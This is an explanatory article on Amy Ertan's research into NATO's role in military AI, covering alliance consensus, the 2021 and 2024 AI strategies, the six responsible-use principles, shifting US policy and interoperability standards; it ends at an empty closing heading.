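# Amy Ertan on NATO and Allied Approaches to Responsible Military AI

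## Amy Ertan's work on military AI and the NATO strategy it addresses

Amy Ertan is a security researcher who studied military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United Kingdom, the United States and the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) between about 2019 and 2022. Her central argument about NATO is that it cannot direct its members' military AI but can bring them towards common norms and standards. She made this case most fully with Maggie Gray, then a student at Stanford University. In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in the Military*, Gray and Ertan (2021) expected that NATO would "likely not be the driving force" behind national programmes, because it has no authority to make a member follow a particular strategy. They saw a smaller role for NATO, which can host discussions, guide national thinking, give states opportunities to develop systems together, and use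 its standardisation office to work out which civilian AI standards suit armed forces.

Ertan did most of this work as a doctoral candidate in information security at Royal Holloway, University of London. According to Royal Holloway, she was also a visiting scholar at the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn from August 2020 to July 2021, and a predoctoral fellow in cybersecurity at Harvard's Belfer Center from July 2020 to July 2022. At the CCDCOE she co-edited *Cyber Threats and NATO 2030* (2020). She approached military AI as a security problem too, asking how such systems fail and who might attack them. In the abstract of a short talk from December 2020, *The Security Implications of AI-Enabled Technology in the Military* (Ertan, 2020), she proposed to map the unintended security consequences of the rush to adopt AI. She called norm-setting urgent because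 military technology tends to pass into civilian life along with its early constraints, or the lack of them.

She later went to work for NATO. The American university William & Mary, in its profile *Amy Ertan*, lists her as a Cyber and Hybrid Policy Officer at NATO headquarters, where she helps develop the alliance's cyber policies. Her two main publications on NATO came out in December 2021, when she was still a doctoral candidate and a fellow at Harvard, so her later job is no reason to read them as the work of a NATO official. The job is more relevant to what she has written since, such as *Regulating lethal autonomous weapon systems* by Christie, Ertan and colleagues (2023), which examines NATO's own principles among others.

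### Consensus and its limits

Twelve states founded NATO with the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949. The alliance had 30 member states, called Allies, when Ertan was writing and has 32 now. The Allies keep their own armed forces and buy most of their own weapons, so national governments make most decisions about military AI.

The Allies make joint decisions by consensus. NATO (2023) explains that it holds no votes and that governments consult until they reach a decision all of them can accept. The same rule binds every committee, from the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main political body, downwards. The treaty does not mention the rule, but it does require unanimity to admit a new member, and according to the Atlantic Council, in *NATO's decision process has an Achilles' heel*, that principle grew over time into a general norm. The Swedish defence research agency FOI (2024) describes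 the rule as a set of practices that has become central to NATO's culture. In 2003, after the Allies had quarrelled over the war in Iraq, some US senators proposed abolishing it, without success. NATO restated the rule in September 2025, in *The consultation process and Article 4* (2025).

Consensus limits what NATO can decide about AI, since one unwilling Ally can hold up a text or negotiate weaker wording. Even after the Allies agree, national ministries have to carry out the decision, and NATO cannot compel a ministry that does nothing. Gray and Ertan rely on both points and add that Allies hesitate to share sensitive information with the whole alliance, either because the information gives them an advantage or because sharing it would expose a weakness. They expected this to restrict the sharing of AI applications and training data in particular.

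Gray and Ertan thought that agreement among 30 states takes time, especially on contentious security questions. NATO describes its consensus negotiations as generally rapid, because members consult so often that they know each other's positions beforehand. NATO may well be right about routine business, but military AI was not routine in 2021. Many Allies had not yet taken a public position on it, and where a government had not formed a position, other members' diplomats could not know it beforehand.

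Gray and Ertan did not think that NATO was the only place where common norms could emerge. States with advanced capabilities might prefer smaller circles of trust, such as the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. Discussions at the United Nations would probably shape interpretations of international law, and private companies were already ahead of governments in the technology. They wrote that NATO was no "silver bullet" for building up military AI or for making its use responsible. Their claim is therefore about what NATO could do. Confirming it would require evidence that Allies had changed their national practice because of something agreed at NATO, and it was too early to look for that evidence in 2021.

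### The strategy of October 2021

On 21 October 2021, NATO defence ministers adopted the alliance's first AI strategy and its first policy on data exploitation (NATO, 2021). AI was one of seven technologies the Allies had prioritised for defence, and NATO planned a strategy for each. Defence ministers had already endorsed a roadmap for "emerging and disruptive technologies" in 2019 and, earlier in 2021, a strategy for carrying it out.

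NATO has not released the full AI strategy. In the public summary, NATO gives it four aims:

- to provide a foundation for NATO and the Allies to lead by example and encourage the responsible development and use of AI in defence;
- to speed up the adoption of AI and improve interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces, systems and data to work together;
- to protect and monitor the Allies' AI technologies and their ability to innovate, which includes putting the strategy's six Principles of Responsible Use into practice;
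- to identify and guard against malicious use of AI by states and other actors.

The summary supports Ertan's view of how NATO works. In it, the Allies commit to "collaboration and cooperation" on AI and present NATO as the transatlantic forum for it. They plan regular high-level dialogues with technology companies and foresee a role for national test centres. They do not create an authority that could order a member to change or withdraw a system.

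Gray and Ertan judged the strategy a useful starting point for discussion and consensus-building, and little more could be claimed for it two months after its adoption. They paraphrase its third aim loosely, as a focus on effective innovation and "additional policy considerations", which omits the protection and monitoring of Allied technology. The omission is odd because their report devotes a whole chapter to the vulnerabilities of AI systems.

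### The evidence behind Ertan's position

Gray and Ertan's report covers all 30 states that then belonged to NATO and has a separate appendix of country profiles. Research on military AI in practice had concentrated on the United States, China and Russia, and they wanted to include smaller countries. They used publicly available government policy papers, military doctrine, manufacturers' descriptions and studies by research institutes. Gray and Ertan acknowledge that states keep much of their military AI secret. Where they found nothing for a country, the cause may therefore be either secrecy or inactivity.

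They also drew on unclassified interviews, conducted between September and December 2020, with anonymous experts employed by NATO. They credit these interviews only in a footnote to the sentence that describes NATO as a facilitating force for military AI. The hopeful half of the central position therefore depends partly on the views of NATO employees, who had some stake in NATO having a role. The sceptical half does not depend on the interviews, since anyone can check it against NATO's published rules.

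The report's survey of national programmes covers them as of January 2021. NATO adopted its strategy nine months later, and Gray and Ertan added their passages on it after writing the rest, so the report cannot show what the strategy changed in any country. They had largely worked out their idea of NATO as a facilitator before the strategy was finished. It is hard to say how much credit they deserve for that, since the NATO staff they interviewed in late 2020 may have had a fair idea of what it would contain.

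The CCDCOE, which published the report, is accredited by NATO but sits outside the alliance's command structure. Its member nations, which include non-NATO countries such as Japan and South Korea, staff and fund it. According to a disclaimer at the front, the report does not necessarily reflect the policy or opinion of the centre or NATO.

Ertan's second main work deals more directly with NATO. In *NATO and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter for a Routledge handbook on AI and national security policy, Christie and Ertan (2021) give an overview of the alliance's emerging AI policies. In the abstract, they discuss NATO as a facilitator of consensus under two "pillars". One is adoption, which covers how the alliance may obtain and develop AI and integrate it into national forces and common activities. The other is responsible state behaviour, which covers how the alliance may answer the demand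 for principles on the use of AI. These pillars closely match the strategy's first two aims.

Edward Hunter Christie's career explains the match. He was a NATO official from 2014 to 2020 and finished as deputy head of its innovation unit. According to his Aspen Institute biography (2021), he was lead author of NATO's 2020 white papers on AI and on autonomous technologies, and then lead consultant to NATO for the AI strategy. The chapter is partly an insider's account. Christie could know what the drafters intended, as few outside scholars could, because the document remains unpublished. He was also writing about a policy he had helped to make, so readers who want to know whether it was a good policy should also consult other assessments.

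In their report, Gray and Ertan cite two sources for their description of the strategy: the official summary and an article that Christie and Zoe Stanley-Lockman wrote for *NATO Review*, the alliance's own magazine. Agreement between the report and the chapter about the strategy is therefore not independent confirmation.

The third work is Ertan's doctoral thesis, *Exploring the Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Contexts* (2022). It draws on unclassified literature, policy documents, observation and expert interviews. The Belfer Center's announcement of her 2020 talk, *Approaching Artificial Intelligence in Military Contexts*, described the interviewees as current and former military, technical and policy experts. Ertan asked them about technical security, hype, the role of private companies, and how states perceive an "AI arms race". In the talk she named the UK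 and the US as her main cases, and the finished thesis also covers NATO.

In the abstract, Ertan divides the problems of military AI into technical ones, such as cyber security and data protection; organisational ones, such as procurement and military culture; and strategic ones. Her main strategic worry is that AI-enabled processes may move too fast for people to understand them or intervene. She also fears that arms-race behaviour will widen the gap between strong and weak states. She sees international military organisations as a productive way to develop norms and common approaches, and considers the opportunities and difficulties NATO faces in that role.

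Interviews of this kind are good evidence of what defence professionals believe. Ertan found that they were increasingly convinced that states must adopt AI to secure or keep "perceived military advantages" over adversaries. The word "perceived" is apt, because the experts' belief does not establish that the advantages are real. Their belief helps explain why governments might adopt AI before agreeing on rules for it, and therefore why she thought norms were urgent.

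### What Ertan means by AI

Gray and Ertan start from the NATO Science and Technology Organization's definition of AI as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that typically require human intelligence". The definition is broad enough to cover two quite different technologies.

In first-wave AI, engineers turn expert knowledge into a long series of if-then rules, which the system applies. The system cannot learn or reason about situations its rules don't cover. Gray and Ertan illustrate the danger with the American Patriot air defence system, which in automatic mode can identify and attack incoming threats without human approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery mistook a British jet for an anti-radiation missile, partly because the jet was flying without its identification signal. The operators authorised the shot that destroyed it. Days later, another Patriot system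 registered a ballistic missile that did not exist and shot down an American jet. Army investigators found that Patriot crews had a culture of "trusting the system without question".

Second-wave AI, or machine learning, learns statistical models from data. The US Department of Defense used it in Project Maven, which began in 2017, to analyse drone footage in the campaign against Islamic State. Such systems depend entirely on their data, but armed forces classify much of what they collect and may not have enough of it, so developers often have to train on simulations that can differ from the real world. An adversary can also corrupt the training data. Gray and Ertan cite an experiment in which poisoning 3 per cent of the data fed to an algorithm raised its error rate from 12 to 23 per cent. Even a soundly trained model can go wrong when someone makes small changes to the images it receives,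 and how to prevent this was an open research question when Gray and Ertan wrote.

Autonomy is distinct from machine learning. Gray and Ertan quote the weapons analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who define it as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. A Patriot battery in automatic mode is autonomous in this sense but uses no machine learning. Project Maven used machine learning to analyse footage and did not fly aircraft or fire weapons.

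Gray and Ertan use "autonomous" mostly for systems that resemble first-wave AI and operate physically on their own, and "AI" for second-wave data analysis, control and decision support. For individual systems, however, they use the label given by the manufacturer or outside experts. This keeps the survey manageable but makes it less accurate. NATO's Allied Command Transformation, which is responsible for modernising the alliance's forces, uses "autonomous" only for systems that respond flexibly to their surroundings and calls those with fixed rules "automated". Gray and Ertan acknowledge in a footnote that many systems described as autonomous would be better called automated. Because manufacturers have an incentive to choose the more impressive term, the inventory probably makes NATO's forces look more advanced than they were.

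This looseness also makes common norms harder to apply. In the public summary of the strategy, the Allies state that its principles apply to all types of AI application, but they do not define AI there, and NATO lists autonomy as a separate priority technology. Some specialists no longer count first-wave, rule-based systems as AI at all. An Ally could therefore endorse all six principles and still hold that they do not cover a rule-based air defence battery, while another Ally applies them to the same equipment.

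## What the six principles commit states to

Even when two governments agree that a system counts as AI, each decides for itself much of what the Principles of Responsible Use require.

### The six principles

Under the lawfulness principle, the Allies commit to developing and using AI in accordance with national and international law, including international humanitarian law (the law on conduct in war) and human rights law, "as applicable". The qualification matters because the Allies have not all accepted the same treaties. The United States, for instance, has never ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which contains detailed rules on targeting. NATO has long accommodated such differences. Steven Hill, its legal adviser until February 2020, cites a description of the practice, in which NATO expects each member to act lawfully under the rules that apply to it rather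 than holding all members to a single body of law (Hill (2020), in *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation*).

The principle of responsibility and accountability commits states to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. A government cannot blame the machine, but it can decide whether the operator, the commander or the official who approved the purchase is responsible. The principle would not have settled how to divide the blame when a Patriot battery shot down a British jet in 2003.

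The explainability and traceability principle requires AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and to be verified and assessed at NATO level, national level or both. An Ally may therefore check its own systems without sharing the results. Simona Soare, a senior lecturer at Lancaster University, told the trade magazine Defence and Security Systems International that there is "no formula" for putting explainability into practice. This is difficult partly because different users need different explanations. Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025), in *Context is Everything*, compare an underwater vehicle that looks for mines with a system that steers satellites away from debris. The vehicle works with noisy data and may have to decide at once, so its operators need confidence levels in real time. Satellite operators usually have hours or days and can audit the calculation before and after.

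Reliability is the most concrete of the six principles. Each application must have explicit, well-defined use cases, and developers must test its safety, security and robustness for those uses throughout its life. The Allies don't specify what test results are good enough, and national certification is sufficient. Defence ministers adopted the principle a year before the release of ChatGPT, and it suits a mine detector better than a large language model, which people can use for almost any purpose.

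Under the governability principle, people must be able to interact "appropriately" with a system, detect and avoid unintended consequences, and disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. The wording does not require a human to approve each attack.

The bias mitigation principle commits the Allies to proactive steps to minimise unintended bias in AI applications and data sets. Elsewhere in the summary, NATO mentions bias based on traits such as gender and ethnicity. But it sets no limit on acceptable bias, so a ministry that looks for bias but cannot remove what it finds has arguably complied.

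### Legal and political force

The Allies "commit to ensuring" that the AI they "develop and consider for deployment" accords with the principles. The words "consider for deployment" extend the commitment to imported systems, so an Ally that buys targeting software abroad has to consider the principles as much as one that writes its own. Other passages are softer. The principles "should be considered a baseline", some Allies already have their own principles, and none of the six affects or supersedes existing national and international obligations.

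The lawfulness principle adds no legal duty because existing law already binds the Allies. Humanitarian law would apply to an AI-guided missile even if NATO had never adopted a strategy. The other five principles go further than existing law in places. For example, no general treaty rule requires military AI to be explainable. But ministers adopted the principles as policy, not as a treaty, so the commitment is political. Other governments can complain about a breach and members of parliament can cite the text when questioning a minister, but no court can enforce the principles.

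The public summary contains no duty on Allies to report what they do, no right for NATO to inspect them, and no penalty for breaking the principles. The unpublished full text could contain more, but that is unlikely, because a year later NATO described national use of its responsible AI tools as voluntary. Soare calls the principles voluntary and says that no mechanism exists to enforce them. She is right about enforcement, and nobody has the job of checking compliance, but "voluntary" understates the wording because the Allies did make a promise.

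### Influence without compulsion

This fits Gray and Ertan's argument that NATO cannot compel its members, and their survey adds some practical support. By early 2021, 23 of the 30 Allies had a national AI strategy, but most of these documents ignored military uses or mentioned them only in passing. Only the United States and France had published a separate military AI strategy. There were few NATO-wide projects. Allies preferred to work with a handful of close partners, and France said openly that it did not want to depend on technologies it could not control. Governments that differed this much would not accept instructions from NATO, which is why Gray and Ertan valued the strategy as a starting point for agreement.

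The same figures give some grounds for optimism. Twenty-eight Allies had no separate military AI strategy that could conflict with NATO's principles, and a ministry without a strategy could adopt them. NATO would then be the facilitator that Christie and Ertan describe in *NATO and Artificial Intelligence*. In *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, Herzog and Kunertova (2024), who interviewed senior officials in Brussels, also call NATO's policy documents a useful starting point. They think NATO could become a leading forum for military uses of new technology, but only if it overhauls many of its bureaucratic habits.

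A text without penalties can still change conduct if governments have another reason to follow it, and defence planning is the obvious candidate. In the NATO Defence Planning Process, Allies agree on the capabilities each should provide and NATO reviews their progress. In the summary of its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO wants "measurable steps" to integrate AI into Allied capabilities through commitments in that process. For responsible use, it wants a growing range of standards, templates and good practices. NATO might therefore tell an Ally that it is adopting AI too slowly, but the public text sets no comparable target for judging whether an Ally's systems are too opaque.

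NATO has some influence over companies through funding. In the revised strategy, NATO expects its innovation accelerator and the NATO Innovation Fund to encourage industry to build AI in accordance with the principles. Responsible development and deployment is a key consideration in the fund's investment process, according to its *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy 2026* (2026). This gives start-ups that want the fund's capital a reason to develop AI responsibly, but it doesn't affect defence ministries using their own budgets.

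Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, told Defence and Security Systems International that continuing review and dialogue among the Allies would keep the principles from remaining "nice words on paper". Without a duty to report, however, the Allies can review only what each government chooses to share.

Soare suggests another restraint, which is that soldiers will refuse to use software they do not trust. This seems too hopeful, because users' trust is poor evidence that a system deserves it. Patriot crews trusted their system too much. Gray and Ertan also cite research in which pilots using a good but imperfect autopilot in a flight simulator tended to make more mistakes, and some went against their own training when the computer prompted them to.

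The best evidence that non-binding principles can spread between countries comes from the United States. In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO's six principles "strongly reflect" them, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024), and the main addition is lawfulness. Within 20 months, 30 countries shared terms drawn largely from one country's policy. The Pentagon later began preparing online guides to responsible AI for allies as well as its own officials, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*. This shows that vocabulary spreads, but it is weaker evidence about conduct. It also suggests that much of the influence came from Washington and reached other countries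 through NATO.

### Two readings of governability

Two Allies can accept the same principle and still differ greatly in how they apply it. In a hypothetical case, both use the same software, which searches drone video for enemy artillery and passes suspected targets to a gun battery. Ally A requires an officer to examine every target and approve every strike. In Ally B, a commander approves an area, a two-hour period and a type of target. The software then directs fire at whatever it finds, while an operator watches and can stop it.

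Both governments consider their human-machine interaction appropriate, watch for unintended consequences, and can switch the software off, so both can say in good faith that they comply with the governability principle.

Now suppose the two allies fight side by side and the software finds 40 targets in ten minutes, which gives Ally A's officer 15 seconds for each. If she takes longer, her battery falls behind, and her government may not want her to act on targets sent by Ally B's system. If she keeps pace, she may approve whatever the screen shows, in which case the stricter rule protects civilians less than it appears to. Neither government can settle the argument by citing the principle's wording.

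Hill anticipated this problem in April 2020, before NATO had an AI policy. He observed that the French, German and American strategies shared some terms and so appeared "to speak the same language", but that it was unclear whether the governments would agree on how to apply those terms to a specific military use. He saw a real risk that they lacked a shared understanding of them. NATO's principles have since made the vocabulary more uniform, but this does not resolve the difference between Allies A and B. Hill proposed more dialogue about legal and ethical frameworks to build trust, which is close to the role Gray and Ertan give NATO.

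Some variation is sensible. Meerveld and Lindelauf combine five military domains, five types of operation and three phases of conflict into 75 contexts, and argue that the principles should be applied differently in each. A program that defends a computer network cannot wait for a person to approve every action, but they hold that weapons in high-intensity combat require full human control. Allies A and B, however, differ over the same tool in the same context. Meerveld and Lindelauf warn that a lack of clear, practical guidance leads to this kind of inconsistency and may reduce trust in the systems.

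NATO confirms in the public summary of its 2022 plan for autonomous systems that the six principles apply to "AI-enabled autonomous systems", but it is still arguable whether they cover a rule-based air defence battery. The summary also lists a shared understanding of autonomous systems as a goal, so the Allies evidently did not have one yet. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement even within the United States on what "autonomous weapons" means.

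### From principles to checks

NATO set up the Data and AI Review Board in October 2022 as its main attempt to make the principles testable. Each Ally nominates one member, who may come from government, universities, companies or civil society. The board produces toolkits, shares good practice and is supposed to develop a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO also told it not to raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

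The board's terms are much stricter for NATO's own organisation than for its members. Inside NATO, AI project leads must periodically assess their own adherence to the principles, and NATO's bodies will have to comply with the certification standard "once issued". Allies "may choose" to use the toolkits, and the board shares information with them for voluntary use. Even the internal checks are fairly gentle, since project leads assess themselves. NATO also planned the certificate as a process standard, which normally tests whether a team followed the right steps. A team can do so and still build a system that performs badly in the field.

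Work on the standard began on 7 February 2023. NATO wanted it to turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably for governability, traceability and reliability, and expected to finish by the end of that year. There is no public sign that it did. In July 2024, NATO was still planning to develop baseline recommendations for testing and certifying AI. In 2026 Tessa McDermid, writing for the NATO Association of Canada, found that NATO had yet to develop an overarching standard for monitoring bias mitigation. NATO may have finished the standard without publishing it, but an unpublished standard would be of little use to the companies it was meant to help. NATO has made more progress on the toolkit. Loutas said that NATO had developed one and would next try it out in major use cases.

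In its 2024 revision, NATO kept the six principles and responded to generative AI. It acknowledged that the newest models are multi-purpose, but did not explain in the public summary how such a model can meet a principle that requires well-defined uses. The main practical addition is a plan for a network of test centres across the alliance. The centres "need to be able to" determine whether an application is safe and accords with the principles, but no Ally has to send them anything. NATO describes itself as a platform for exchanging information and good practice, which is almost exactly the role Gray and Ertan had predicted.

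The revised strategy appears to be NATO's latest general policy on AI, because it is the newest strategy in the NATO Library's list of the alliance's AI documents. On the public record, then, no Ally had to submit a system to NATO for assessment or certification as of late 2026.

### The change in American policy

The United States, whose principles NATO had largely adopted, changed course in January 2026. The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, says in its new AI strategy that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It wants to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release and to give three million military and civilian staff access to AI. It bans models with "ideological 'tuning'" and orders officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, so that suppliers cannot impose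 narrower limits. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, said that responsible AI now means "objectively truthful" AI, employed securely and within the law, and that the days of "equitable AI" were gone.

This definition still includes lawfulness, but of the six principles it is least compatible with bias mitigation. In 2021 the Allies agreed to minimise bias based on traits such as gender and ethnicity, and it is hard to see how a department that rejects "equitable AI" shares that aim. American officials could say that removing ideological tuning is their way of reducing bias. Hill's worry about shared words applies to this principle, which the United States helped to write.

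Reliability is also under pressure. The memorandum's list of "blockers" includes testing and certification policies that slow experimentation and fielding. Defense One (2026) reported that the department counts responsible AI among the blockers it wants to eliminate, which is a slight overstatement because the memorandum deals with responsible AI under a separate heading. A new board may waive requirements that do not come from statute. Since a political commitment made at NATO is not a statute, the board may be able to waive an internal Pentagon rule that puts a NATO principle into practice, but it cannot waive a rule enacted by Congress.

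President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, June 2026) is closer to the NATO text. He orders faster adoption of AI but also requires it to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and keeps commanders accountable for its lawful use. Controllability means the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is similar to governability. He also orders that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, be updated within 90 days. That directive matters more than either memorandum in determining how much human judgement American forces must exercise over a weapon.

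The Pentagon has not clearly abandoned its older principles either. An undated page from its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) offers a toolkit for putting the "DoW AI Ethical Principles" into practice. Somebody must have revised the page after the department changed its name, since it uses the initials "DoW", but perhaps before the January strategy, which orders the office to bring all existing AI guidance into line.

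ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from an Estonian research institute, concludes that the United States has "cast aside" many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy. That is fair on speed and bias but too sweeping on control and accountability, which the June memorandum keeps. The brief is more persuasive about Europe's position. European governments had assumed that American policy would stay within the consensus and that the American AI-enabled weapons they bought would comply with the agreed principles.

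Other allies can raise the United States' commitment at NATO, but the public texts give them no way to enforce it. Their own commitment still covers any system they consider deploying, whoever built it. To keep its commitment, a European ministry that buys American AI will have to ask for the test evidence itself and write that requirement into the contract.

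## Interoperability, data sharing and common standards

A ministry that has good test evidence for its own AI system still has to use that system alongside other countries' forces. Gray and Ertan warn that "siloed innovation", with each country developing military AI separately, will make it harder to share data and AI applications in multinational operations. They also warn that a growing capability gap between Allies may leave some less able to respond to adversaries who use AI to fight faster.

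They describe this problem in a few lines and give no example of it from a joint operation, but a hypothetical case shows how it could arise. Two countries each train software to find enemy vehicles in drone video. One country's developers label 12 types of vehicle and the other's label four. The two programs record positions in different formats, and a confidence score of 90 per cent is based on different tests in each. When the two forces fight together, one program's detections may not load in the other, or they may load and mislead the officers who read them. Staff can translate the reports by hand, but they then lose the speed that justified buying the software.

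The capability gap also grows because countries that already have data, and people who know how to use it, can improve their systems faster. A small army then has to either rely on a partner's analysis that it cannot check or work more slowly than the forces around it.

Incompatibility and the capability gap do not always affect the same countries. According to Gray and Ertan's equipment lists, 12 Allies, including Bulgaria, Hungary and North Macedonia, use the same small American drone, the RQ-11 Raven. Turkey, which Gray and Ertan rank among the world's most advanced drone developers, makes ten of the 11 systems listed in its entry. Weaker Allies tend to buy abroad and so often end up with compatible equipment, while stronger ones can afford to build their own. Buying American equipment can therefore make an Ally more compatible, but it also makes that Ally more dependent on the United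 States.

### What the survey counted

Gray and Ertan counted 23 Allies with national AI strategies, two with military ones, and 25 that used at least some AI-enabled or autonomous systems. Their country table matches all three figures, but their country profiles do not. According to the profiles, Slovakia had no AI strategy, only a plan for digital transformation that mentioned civilian uses of AI, which lowers the number of national strategies to 22. Turkey published its strategy in August 2021, seven months after the survey's stated date, so the better figure for January 2021 is 21. The main text also lists Bulgaria among the countries still writing a strategy, although the profiles date its strategy to December 2020.

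These errors are small and don't change the contrast between civilian and military planning. Only France, the United States and the German army had their own military AI strategies, and the German army's did not cover the other German services. The Netherlands and Hungary were writing theirs.

The figure of 25 should be interpreted with more caution. It includes Iceland, which has no army and qualifies only because its coast guard operates autonomous underwater vehicles. Croatia qualifies with two underwater vehicles that the United States donated. Some of the listed equipment was not in service. Belgium's entry, for instance, lists a drone that the army retired in mid-2020 and the F-35 fighter, which Belgium did not expect to receive until 2024.

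Most of the systems were also first-wave, such as vehicles that follow programmed routes, air defence systems, and missiles that guide themselves to a target after launch. Armed forces have used such equipment for decades, so the figure counts Allies with some automation, not those with machine learning. Gray and Ertan's list of data-analysis programmes is a better guide to machine learning. Its six entries all come from France, Spain or the United States. The list is incomplete, because Turkey's Kargu attack drone, which uses machine learning to recognise targets, appears under vehicles instead. But the gap between Allies in machine learning was clearly much wider than "25 of 30" suggests.

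### Why Allies hold back

Gray and Ertan see benefits in allies working together. Allies could pool their scarce training data, share their few military AI experts, and make their systems compatible from the start, which is usually cheaper than connecting them later.

Secrecy, the difficulty of managing a project with 30 members, and France's wish for technological sovereignty all hinder joint projects. So do tensions between individual Allies. Turkey is a plausible example, although Gray and Ertan do not use it as one. Its defence procurement agency wanted more domestic autonomous systems partly because many foreign suppliers had restricted exports to Turkey. Some Allies also have little to offer a joint project. Albania and Montenegro each had only a few thousand active military personnel and almost no investment in military AI. Cost alone can keep a country out, as when Lithuania declined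 to join its Baltic neighbours in developing the THeMIS, an Estonian ground robot.

Public opinion may also discourage joint projects. Gray and Ertan cite an Ipsos survey in which 61 per cent of respondents across 26 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons. A government facing strong opposition at home has reason to avoid a project whose other members might use the resulting technology more freely.

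The most useful training data come from real operations, and these are the data governments are least willing to share. The Allies with the most data would also gain least from a common pool, since they would contribute more than they received. They may still want weaker partners to be able to fight beside them, but that is a reason to share a finished product rather than the data behind it. Gray and Ertan list the benefits of sharing for the alliance as a whole but do not address why an Ally with plenty of data would contribute to a common pool.

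### Smaller groups

In practice, Allies chose a few partners for each purpose. The United States set up the AI Partnership for Defense, which first met in September 2020 to discuss good practice and the responsible use of AI. Seven of its 13 founding members belonged to NATO: the United States, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, France, Norway and the United Kingdom. Germany, Italy, Poland and Turkey, also NATO members, were not founders. The other six founders were Australia, Finland, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. Finland and Sweden have since joined NATO, so new members have brought some of the partnership's ideas into the alliance.

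The Five Eyes partnership is narrower still, since only three of its five members (the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada) belong to NATO. Its members already exchange secret intelligence, which removes one of the main obstacles to sharing data. If they adopt a common format, other Allies could end up having to follow it without having had a say in it.

Other groups of countries developed equipment together. Poland, Germany and the Netherlands worked on AI for electronic warfare. France, Germany and Spain were developing an AI-enabled fighter aircraft, the Future Combat Air System, and the United Kingdom and Italy were developing another, the Tempest. Both teams planned a "combat cloud" through which aircraft would share data. Small groups are easier to run than NATO-wide projects, but their systems may not work with those of other groups. Unless the two fighter teams agreed on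 how to connect their clouds, Europe would have two incompatible networks instead of five national ones.

### What a common standard would have to settle

Gray and Ertan think NATO is "uniquely positioned" to help with standardisation. They take the argument from Zoe Stanley-Lockman, who observed that the NATO Standardization Office is the largest military standardisation body and could identify where military AI needs its own standards. Standardisation is the most convincing part of their case for NATO. Countries can agree on a data format without revealing any data, and a small army can write the format into a purchase contract even if it has no AI experts. A standard also lets separate groups of Allies connect their projects.

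A data standard would have to specify how developers label objects, record time and position, and identify the sensor that produced an image. It would also have to require a record of who changed the data, which countries may see them, and whether a recipient may train a new model on them. It need not lead to a single NATO data set. *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, a CSIS paper, recommends data sets tailored to particular uses and predicts that a one-size-fits-all approach will fail.

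For testing, Allies would have to agree on the conditions in which a system must work, how many false alarms and missed targets are tolerable, and when an update requires a new test. They would also have to decide whether to accept each other's results. NATO's planned certificate is a process standard, so it would leave most of these questions open.

Human control is harder to standardise because governments disagree about it for legal and ethical reasons. A standard could make those disagreements manageable without resolving them, for example by requiring software to attach a record to every suspected target showing whether a person had examined it, for how long and with what information. A country that insists on human review could then identify targets that came from a partner that does not.

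Allies would need common definitions for common standards to work. The German army excludes weapons "not primarily intended to apply lethal force against people" from its definition of lethal autonomous weapons. An air defence system that fires at missiles therefore falls outside the definition, and a NATO rule for "lethal autonomous weapons" might not apply to that system in Germany.

CSIS adds that standards are harder to set because members differ in their ethical views, threat assessments and infrastructure. NATO's inability to enforce standards matters less for technical formats than for ethical principles, because an Ally that ignores a data format soon finds that it cannot exchange data but may notice no consequence from ignoring a principle. NATO's advantage in standardisation is therefore likely to be greatest for data and weakest for human control.

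### Errors that spread between Allies

Gray and Ertan argue that closer collaboration would help Allies deal with the security weaknesses of AI. More experts could find more flaws, but sharing also spreads the flaws that nobody finds. If an adversary corrupts one country's training data and the data are in a common pool, every country that trains on them may end up with a faulty model.

Gray and Ertan cite several ways of poisoning data, including bribed or disloyal insiders, hacking, and errors planted in public data sets. An adversary can also behave deceptively for months so that the software learns a false pattern. Good computer security will not prevent this, because nobody has broken into anything and the recordings are genuine. A shared model also gives an enemy more to gain from finding a weakness. In one experiment they describe, researchers altered a picture of a panda with noise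 too faint for people to notice, and the software identified it as a gibbon with over 99 per cent certainty. An enemy who found a similar trick against software used across NATO could deceive many armies at once, whereas incompatible national systems at least fail in different ways.

Brittleness is a more immediate problem for coalitions. A brittle system works only in conditions close to those its designers prepared it for, and a joint operation exposes it to other countries' vehicles, signals and procedures. The designers may have known little about these, particularly if those countries kept the details secret.

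The American Patriot battery that shot down a British jet in 2003 failed in this way. Gray and Ertan take the case from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*. The jet's missing identification signal is the important detail for coalitions. These signals let friendly forces recognise an aircraft, so the two countries already had a technical means of avoiding the accident. A useful standard would therefore have to cover both the signal and what a system does when an ally's signal fails.

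According to Gray and Ertan, a rule requiring human approval would not have saved the jet, because the crew gave that approval based on the machine's error. Excessive trust in the machine can lead a crew to approve such an error, and a foreign crew may be especially likely to trust the screen if it has little experience with the partner's aircraft.

The Patriot case is limited evidence about interoperability. No agreement between countries would have prevented the second Patriot error, which destroyed an American jet. The case also does not involve poisoned data, because Patriot uses no machine learning.

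### Cooperation since 2021

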